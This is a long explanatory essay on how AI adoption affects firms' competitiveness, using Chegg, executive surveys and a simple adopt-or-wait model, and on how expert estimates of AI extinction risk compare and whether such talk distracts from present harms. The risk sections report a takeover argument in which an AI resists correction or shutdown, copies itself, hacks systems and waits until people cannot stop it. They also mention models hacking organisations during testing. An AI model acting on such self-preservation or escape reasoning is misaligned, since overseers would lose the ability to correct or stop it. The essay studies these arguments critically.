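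A company can lose customers to AI in two ways. AI can provide what the company sells, so customers no longer need the company, or competitors can use AI to make the same product better or more cheaply. Adopting AI sooner is a natural defense against competitors, but it may not help a company whose product people can now get from a chatbot.

### A company whose product AI replaced

Chegg, an American company, sells subscriptions to students who want step-by-step answers to homework questions, which ChatGPT can provide for free. In May 2023 its then chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing new sign-ups, and the share price fell by almost half in a day. Three years later, in the second quarter of 2026, sales were $51.85 million, 50.7% lower than a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026).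 EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports a 40% fall in the third quarter, to $46.5 million, as weaker website traffic cut into subscriptions.

Faster adoption would probably not have saved Chegg. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Chegg announced CheggMate, a tutor built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Few companies moved sooner. But a better answering service was of little use when students could get acceptable answers elsewhere for free. Google later began showing AI-written answers above its search results, so students could get an answer without visiting Chegg, whatever AI tools it offered. Chegg sued Google in 2025, arguing that these answers kept visitors away from its site.

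Chegg might have done better by selling something else, as it is now trying to do. Its 2026 press release, *New Research Reveals Second-Language Anxiety Is Causing Employees to Stay Silent*, presents Busuu, its language-learning service, as an AI-powered platform for communicating at work.

Duolingo, an online education company that teaches languages through an app, has kept growing despite AI. Its revenue rose by 13.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $309 million, and its daily users by 29%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). Duolingo was also an early user of GPT-4, so the speed of adoption can't explain why it and Chegg fared so differently. Their products may explain the difference, because people may pay Duolingo for structure and a daily habit as much as for answers. Two companies are very little evidence, though. Chegg's case shows that AI can destroy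 a business, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because people cite Chegg for how dramatic its fall was.

### What nearly 6,000 executives reported

For companies whose products still sell, the danger depends on how much AI helps their competitors. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best international evidence. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the researchers asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 companies in four countries the same questions, with help from central banks in three of those countries. The American and British executives were not paid to take part, and the funders don't sell AI.

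| Country | Companies using AI | Report no effect on productivity in the past three years | Expected productivity gain over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 91% | 2.3% |
| United Kingdom | 71% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 89% | 1.4% |

More than 90% also reported no effect on the number of people they employed. Some of these answers are to be expected, since 31% of the companies used no AI. But even if every company that noticed an effect on productivity used AI, only about 16% of users (11 of every 69) noticed one. Australia had the smallest share of users and the largest share reporting an effect, so wider use doesn't guarantee bigger results.

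Yotzov and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.29% over three years, counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. For the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Their past forecasts of their own sales and staffing had been accurate, but nobody can yet check their forecasts about AI.

A gain of 1.4% wouldn't give a competitor much room to cut prices. A company that spends 30% of its revenue on wages would save about 0.4% of revenue. But 1.4% is an average. While 60% of companies expected no effect, 12% expected a gain of more than 5%. A gain of 7.5% would save the same company about 2% of its revenue, enough to matter in an industry with thin profit margins, so a slow adopter has more to fear from a rival with unusually large gains than from a typical one.

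Executives reported what AI had done to their own companies, but they weren't asked whether they had lost customers to a rival's AI, so an executive could truthfully report no effect and still be losing business. But if so few companies have gained anything from AI, not many can have used it to take customers from others.

### Faster work that doesn't reach the customer

American finance executives were more positive in a survey of nearly 750 companies, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). About 59% of the companies had invested in AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025.

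Baslandze and colleagues also asked how much AI had changed each company's revenue and number of employees. From those answers they calculated a second estimate of the gain:

$$\text{implied gain}\approx\text{change in revenue due to AI}-\text{change in employment due to AI}$$

with both changes in percent. This came to only 0.6%, a third of the gain the executives perceived. For 2026, the executives expected a perceived gain of 3.0%, while their revenue and staffing forecasts implied 1.8%.

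The researchers think the gap is mostly a delay, with better work in one year raising sales in the next. They point out that the implied gain for 2026 is about the same as the perceived gain for 2025. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same optimistic executives, who may have overestimated AI's benefits, for example by counting time saved on reports that don't increase sales.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses 300 million work records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. Where AI agents wrote code, reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. A rival that adopts these tools can therefore have much faster programmers without releasing products much faster.

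Most adoption is also easy to copy. *AI, productivity, and work*, a summary for general readers by Baslandze and colleagues, calls adoption "widespread but shallow". Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at smaller companies and 54% at large ones. A latecomer can buy the same subscriptions next month, so a rival with only subscriptions has little lead.

### Comparing like with like

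Companies that use AI often do better than those that don't, but many of them were doing better already. In Britain, where Yotzov and colleagues had the most detailed data, larger, more productive and better-paying companies were more likely to use AI, as were younger companies and those with younger directors. A company with ambitious young managers may buy AI and grow quickly even if the AI contributes nothing.

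Comparing companies by how much they use AI can also understate its benefits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers large American companies from 2016 to 2025, finds that heavier users of AI did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. One possible reason is that, outside the technology industry, companies with less productive staff find AI more attractive. AI could then be helping these companies even if their revenue per employee remains below their rivals'.

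In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) tried to separate AI's effect from these differences, using data on more than 12,000 European and American companies from 2019 to 2024. European adopters were about 16% more productive than non-adopters of similar size and age in the same country and industry. The lead shrank to 2.8% once the researchers also accounted for investment, profits, debt and total assets.

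The researchers then matched each European company with the five most similar American ones, and looked at whether most of those American companies used AI rather than whether the European company did. This helps separate the effect of AI from that of good management, because a talented manager in Lyon may adopt AI and also raise productivity in other ways, but can't influence what companies in Ohio do. They estimated a productivity gain of 4.1%, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 7.8%.

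Even this estimate may be too high. The researchers matched companies partly on whether they developed new products and closely monitored their performance. Both habits could raise productivity without AI, and the final calculation did not control for either. The survey also counted "big data analytics" as AI, and most of its data come from before chatbots were widely used. Most of the gains went to medium-sized and large companies, so small companies had less to lose by waiting.

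In a study of listed companies around the world, early AI adoption looked worse before ChatGPT's release than after it. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used a language model to search transcripts of more than 340,000 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described using AI in two consecutive quarters. They paired each of 1,296 adopters with a non-adopter in the same sector that had been similar in size, profitability and growth.

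Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue per employee grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their counterparts. Afterwards it grew about 1.6 points a year faster, although this difference could be due to chance. Rice and Guerrini interpret the pattern as a *J-curve*, in which a company loses output while it reorganizes around a new technology and gains only later.

Adopters also added staff more slowly after ChatGPT's release, by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Their total revenue did not grow statistically significantly faster than that of non-adopters. They may have become more efficient, but there is no clear sign that they took customers from slower companies. The study also can't rule out that companies already planning to cut staff were more likely to talk to investors about AI.

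### Can latecomers catch up?

There is little direct evidence yet, because generative AI is too new for anyone to have followed late adopters for long. The answer depends on whether AI provides a one-time gain or a continuing one. If it makes a company 4% more productive just once, a company that adopts it two years after a rival is 4% behind for those two years and then catches up. If it adds 4% every year after adoption, the late company is about 8% behind when it starts and stays that far behind.

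*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) proposes a way to test which of these is closer to the truth using Canadian business records. So far, Agyekum has tried it only on artificial data, to check that it works. Agyekum also points out that early adopters may be the companies with the most to gain. If so, later adopters should expect smaller gains, but they would also have lost less by waiting.

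It is hard to say which companies are late to adopt AI, because estimates of how many use it vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues put use among American companies at 78%, while the US Census Bureau's figure from about the same time was roughly 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, whereas Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing. In Canada, 19.2% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services by the second quarter of 2026, up from 6.1% two years earlier. A company that doesn't use AI is therefore in the majority by the government figures, but in a shrinking minority by the executives' survey.

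### How quickly could these findings go out of date?

Companies that are slow to adopt AI could lose out within a year or two, because the models are changing faster than researchers can study their effects. The European data end in 2024, and the surveys of executives were finished by January 2026. In Britain, the share of companies using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far (they completed most of their analysis in June 2026). Most American companies use AI lightly or not at all. But the economists cite an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year, and evidence that new models can complete increasingly long programming tasks. They think "large and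 persistent" effects on productivity are likely.

In October 2026, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). That claim is stronger than the survey evidence supports, since a minority of executives report gains, but it suggests that better models had not yet transformed ordinary businesses.

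The studies are therefore better evidence about companies that were slow up to 2025 than about those that will be slow in 2027. Better models could make waiting more harmful, but they could also help latecomers, who will start with a cheaper and more capable product than early adopters did.

### Adopt now or wait a year?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. Let $p$ be the probability that AI pays off for a company, $V$ what it is worth if it does, and $C$ the cost of adopting it. Let $d$ be what the company loses to rivals if it waits a year and AI does pay off. Adopting now costs $C$ whatever happens, so on average it is worth

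$$pV-C$$

If the company waits, it finds out whether AI pays and spends the money only if it does. Waiting is worth

$$p(V-C-d)$$

Adopting now is better when the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

$$pd>(1-p)C$$

The left side is the average amount a company loses to rivals by waiting, and the right side is the average amount it wastes by adopting now. Suppose AI costs $10 million and has a 70% chance of paying off. The average waste is $3 million, so adopting now is better only if a year's delay would cost the company more than about $4.3 million when AI does pay off. If the chance is 30%, the delay would have to cost more than about $23 million.

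Falling prices strengthen the case for waiting. If the cost drops to $5 million next year, waiting is worth $p(V-5-d)$ and the condition becomes

$$pd>C-5p$$

With a 70% chance of success, $d$ must now exceed about $9.3 million, more than twice as much as before.

$V$ must exceed next year's cost plus $d$ for late adoption to be worthwhile. At the break-even points, that sum is about $14.3 million in both examples. If $V$ is lower, a 70% chance of earning it doesn't cover the $10 million cost, so the company shouldn't adopt now.

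The calculation also assumes that a failed project is worth nothing, that the company cares only about average results, and that a year's wait settles whether AI pays. The last assumption is the shakiest. A company can watch its rivals, but it may learn whether AI suits its own work only by trying it. If waiting teaches it nothing and it goes ahead next year anyway, the break-even points are much lower:

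| During the year's wait | Adopt now if the loss to rivals would exceed |
|---|---|
| Company learns whether AI pays, cost stays at $10 million | $4.3 million |
| Company learns whether AI pays, cost falls to $5 million | $9.3 million |
| Company learns nothing, cost stays at $10 million | Zero |
| Company learns nothing, cost falls to $5 million | $7.1 million |

In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, more than half of companies with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $20,000 or less on AI in 2026. If a $20,000 project has a 70% chance of success and its cost won't fall, losing about $8,600 to rivals by waiting would justify starting now. Waiting makes much more sense for a large custom system than for a subscription.

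The calculation doesn't work for a company in Chegg's position, because it applies only if adopting now prevents the loss $d$. If AI replaces the company's product, the company loses that money whether or not it adopts now, so the loss is no reason to adopt sooner.

### The costs of moving too early

The most obvious cost of adopting AI is money spent on projects that fail or run over budget. *CFOs spending heavily on AI* (Cohn, 2026) describes a U.S. Bank survey in which many corporate finance leaders worried about overspending on AI. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organizations would need at least several business days to pause their use of AI if costs exceeded approved limits. Deloitte sells advice on such problems, so it has a reason to publicize them.

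A failed project does more harm if the company borrowed to pay for it, because the company must keep paying interest on something worthless. Suppose failure would cause $5 million of financial trouble on top of the project's $10 million cost. If the project has a 70% chance of success and the price won't fall, adopting now is justified only if waiting would lose the company at least about $6.4 million to rivals, up from $4.3 million without that extra trouble.

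Rice and Guerrini found no clear rise in debt among AI adopters as a whole, but debt at medium-sized adopters rose by about 3% of total assets compared with similar non-adopters. The data don't show what the money was for, so these companies may have borrowed for reasons other than AI. Debt is unlikely to be the main danger for most ordinary companies, because the median company in the American survey expected to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026.

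A company can also harm itself by acting on productivity gains from AI that haven't arrived. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that some companies are cutting jobs anyway, and that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. If the gains don't come, a company that has dismissed experienced staff may have to hire and train replacements, which is much harder than cancelling an AI subscription.

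### Skills and data take time

Advocates of early adoption reasonably argue that a company can buy software in a day but may need years to learn to use it well. Aldasoro and colleagues found larger productivity gains among adopters that had also invested in software and data or in training their workers. Among American companies that had not invested in AI in 2025, 36% gave an untrained workforce as a reason. A company that postpones training until the technology is mature may still not be ready to use it then.

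This means a year's delay can cost more than a year's lost sales, so $d$ may be larger than it first appears. But some early learning also goes out of date. Workarounds for the flaws of a 2024 chatbot are of little use with a model that no longer has them, and a latecomer can sometimes hire people who learned at another company's expense.

Accurate, well-organized records and a staff that knows how to check AI's work keep their value whichever model a company eventually uses. A company can start on both with a cheap subscription. There is more reason to wait on custom systems, which make up 31% of planned AI spending at large American companies, because newer models may make them obsolete before they recoup their cost.

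## How far do experts share the fear of extinction?

Most AI researchers accept that AI could cause human extinction, but most do not think it likely. In a large 2023 survey, their median estimate of the probability was 5%. Members of the public who see a real but modest risk are therefore in line with researchers, while those who think extinction is likely are more worried than most researchers.

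### From 5% in 2023 to the forecasts of 2026

The 5% figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". TIME (2024) reported that a majority said 5% or more. Newspaper headlines turned this into a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so the researchers' figure for extinction alone may have been lower.

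That survey is now three years old. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows their median answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
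|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is only a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe that kills everyone can't be more likely than one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so these experts' figures for extinction should be no higher than those in the table. Even so, a 0.08% chance of losing 800 million people is an expected loss of 640,000 lives. Price's suggested limit, based on aviation, was 800 lives.

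The panel was more worried than the public about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public's median was 35%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

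The estimates that made news in the fall of 2026 were much higher. According to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which is close to Hubinger's estimate. Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, told New York's city council that the chance of AI taking over civilization was about one in three, as the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported in *“AI风险吹哨人”作证* (Gao, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But researchers who think the risk is negligible have less reason to speak up, so public statements are a poor guide to what researchers in general believe.

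Surveys can also overrepresent people who are worried about AI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of a group of forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI loosely describes them as junior AI professionals with an outlook fairly common within the AI safety community, so they may be more worried than AI researchers in general.

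The format of the question can matter even more. A 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier survey in which people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events for comparison, the estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Researchers may handle small probabilities better than most people, but their 5% is still better read as a sign of serious doubt than as a measurement.

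Asking a chatbot doesn't help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the researchers' question, with the caveat that their answers probably echo published expert surveys and other training data.

### Do researchers want to slow down?

More than half of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle covered in November 2026 favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Sandle took this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

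A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily want to slow down, and so could one who worries only about jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show that more than half expect a catastrophe. The response rate also matters, because people alarmed by the subject may be more likely to answer. In other recent surveys of AI researchers, about one in ten or fewer replied.

Other evidence also suggests that the unease is real, although none of it comes from a representative sample. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent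 risks.

### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

A University College London survey seems to contradict this. In June and July 2024, the team asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, which ranked 16th (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Even hype about AI ranked higher than existential risk (5.1%).

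Both results can be true because the two surveys' questions were different. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity, and is certain that it is already spreading misinformation, could answer "5%" in one survey and "misinformation" in the other. Similarly, many American voters called extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top issues.

The 3.4% also leaves out closely related answers: 4.0% named alignment and control, and 1.0% named human disempowerment. The three categories together make up at most 8.4%, because one answer could count in several categories. Some of those who named malicious use may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic, though the typical answer described a more ordinary kind of misuse.

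Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the question covered only each researcher's greatest worry, not their second or third. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything). Yet 51% of the same researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and 24% disagreed.

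The researchers were more positive about AI than the public. 9% thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey.

These answers may not represent the profession today. The team invited 99,516 people and analyzed 4,260 responses, or about 4%. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The survey also came two years before AI models hacked into other organizations during testing.

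### What experts disagree about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with AI experience and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

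Field found that opinions fell into two clusters. One group thinks of AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that its owners can always turn off. The other thinks that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and may become uncontrollable. The less people knew about AI safety research, the less concerned they tended to be. For example, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

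Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about "instrumental convergence", a central idea in AI safety research, and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field's sample included a few safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very concerned.

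Field also randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages, including a summary of the safety case by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever passage they read. A short text can't replace years of study, but if sceptics doubted the risk only because they hadn't heard the arguments, we might expect reading one to change their opinions more.

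Values don't seem to explain the disagreement either. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, both regard extinction as unacceptable and describe today's technology in much the same way. They differ over how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the finding is encouraging, because evidence can settle disagreements about causes and forecasts more easily than disagreements about values.

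### The case for concern in five steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual argument that AI could escape control and destroy humanity. In outline, it goes like this:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat.
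2. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. An AI can't finish its task if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running and to acquire resources. This is instrumental convergence.
3. AI becomes far more capable than people, perhaps quickly, because AI systems help to build better AI systems.
4. When people notice that the AI is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or shut it down, it resists.
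5. Because it is much better than people at planning and persuasion, they can't regain control.

The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. People could also cause a catastrophe more directly by using AI to make weapons. Swoboda and colleagues mention that researchers easily repurposed an AI designed to find medicines to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons.

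Each of the five steps could fail, and small differences of opinion about them add up. If someone gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

or about one in three, which is Turner's estimate. Someone who gives each step 50% gets

$$0.5^5\approx 0.03$$

or 3%, close to the 2023 median. Nobody knows these probabilities, and experts don't necessarily reach their estimates this way. But the example shows how two people can find every step plausible and still end up ten times apart.

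### Can AI improve itself?

Much of the recent debate is about the third step. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) writes that this idea was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that AI's abilities in programming, mathematics and research now make it seem plausible. Conitzer adds that we don't even have a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

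*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes self-improvement as a cycle in which each round of improvements makes the next round easier. The cycle may involve many AI agents, human researchers and computers, not just one program rewriting its own code. Evidence that AI helps researchers is not yet evidence of such a cycle, because faster programming doesn't speed up research much if people still have to wait for experiments to finish.

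Klainerman, a sceptic, accepts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that some systems can already propose and test changes that make them better at changing themselves, but argues that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to change how they work. They also distinguished intelligence from power, arguing that people can decide how much control to give an AI however clever it becomes, and that companies have good commercial reasons not to rely on systems they can't control.

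This is a strong argument about the economy as a whole, and the small effects that most companies have reported from AI so far support it. It is less convincing about AI companies, because a cycle of self-improvement could begin inside a few laboratories while most businesses were still experimenting with chatbots. Jacob Coxon told New York's city council that AI now writes most of the code in his former line of work and that people no longer check it as carefully. If that is typical, some developers are already giving up control for speed, even though Narayanan and Kapoor expected commercial caution to discourage this.

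### Are the people who warn biased or fallible?

Critics have accused both individual researchers and surveys of bias. Scientific American suggested that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues objected that an organization focused on existential risk ran it. Grace and colleagues took steps to reduce bias and to check whether people with particular views were more likely to respond. As for individuals, in a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and claimed that many executives tone down their fears in public, but his word alone can't prove either claim.

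If the critics are right and the researchers' 5% is ten times too high, the risk would still be 0.5%, or 1 in 200, which is enormous for an outcome this severe. Bias is a reason to discount an estimate, but not to replace it with zero. Ordinary error is as likely to make the estimates too low as too high.

A separate argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call the "Argument from Human Frailty", is also based on human fallibility. Its supporters say that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, reckless or malicious. They argue that we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, so we don't need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

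Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research teams could each act responsibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. Supporters of the argument could count that as human failure, but then almost any technological disaster would qualify, and the advice to reduce human failure would give us no guidance. To learn which failures matter most, we might have to study the scenarios that supporters say we can neglect.

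The argument also provides no evidence that the risk is low, since it is about how to spend money on safety. People have always been careless and sometimes malicious, so if a catastrophe requires only carelessness or malice, the danger is greater than if it required something rare.

### Would there be chances to intervene?

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a very short answer to the threat of a doomsday computer, which was "don't build one". Others point out that even a superintelligent AI would need people to supply electricity and chips, and that governments could refuse to connect it to weapons. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.)

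Swoboda and colleagues think most of these opportunities would come too late. A superintelligence could copy itself to other computers, hack into systems, and persuade people to help it. Turner made a similar point in New York, saying that such an AI would probably wait to act until people could no longer shut it down.

This reply works only if the AI is already extremely capable when people first have to deal with it. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems may misbehave first and give people time to respond. LeCun expects new defenses to follow each new danger and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

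Yampolskiy objects that the defenses would have to work forever, because nobody gets a second chance after extinction. If the chance of losing control were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

But that assumes safety never improves. If better methods halved the yearly risk every ten years, the chance of ever losing control would be only about 18%. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but it doesn't follow that disaster is nearly certain.

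Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Uuk, who wrote the paper with Swoboda, works for the institute. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* say that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggests that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Leading AI researchers warn in Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) that the world isn't ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion".

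Governments can act quickly when they want to, though. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People will probably have chances to intervene, but it is much less certain that they will use them.

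### Low risk now, uncertain risk later

People can take the long-term danger seriously and still think that today's AI is fairly safe. In an October 2026 review, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

METR judged the risk low mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities, so the judgement needs repeating whenever the models improve. There would be more reason to expect the next models to be safe too if METR had reached its judgement because Anthropic had made its models reliably well-behaved.

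This also explains how Hubinger could fear extinction within a decade without being alarmed by current models. The fear is about future models, so sceptics don't refute it by pointing out, correctly, that today's chatbots can't destroy humanity.

### Which public beliefs would experts call errors?

Most experts would call certainty in either direction a mistake. In September 2026, 17% of Americans called it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. If they meant that it will, very few researchers would agree. Researchers' answers are just as hard to reconcile with the view that it could never happen. A few well-known experts, such as Yampolskiy and LeCun, hold views close to one extreme or the other, but they can't both be right, so everyone else has good reason to be less confident.

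Serious researchers do worry about extinction by AI, so it is wrong to dismiss the fear as "only science fiction." That description is partly right about the version in films. One of Field's participants said the top misconception is that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as it does in many movies.

Few experts would say that highly capable AI is centuries away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming that this happens this century. In a survey of 475 members of an AI research association, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but the question was about one way of building AGI, not how long it would take. Experts do disagree about whether to worry now.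 In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

Experts also disagree about whether advanced AI would resist being turned off, whether it could rapidly improve itself, and whether people would act in time. Since there is no expert consensus on these questions, members of the public who take either side aren't ignoring one, though they may turn out to be wrong.

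## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people worry less about the harms AI is already causing. In the best experiments so far, headlines about an AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without consistently lowering their concern about jobs, bias or misinformation. There is much less evidence on whether talk of extinction has distracted governments and funders.

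### One accusation, two claims

The distraction hypothesis became prominent in June 2023, a few weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*, when *Nature* published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, as quoted by Price, compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors complained that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and regulation.

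In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argued that the real threats are wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged the public and regulators not to be misled.

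The worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some experts in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* also thought stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues.

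The accusation is that people who hear about extinction become less concerned about immediate harms, and that governments, funders and newspapers spend less time and money on those harms. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, voters might stay just as worried about deepfakes while a ministry moves its staff to studying rogue AI.

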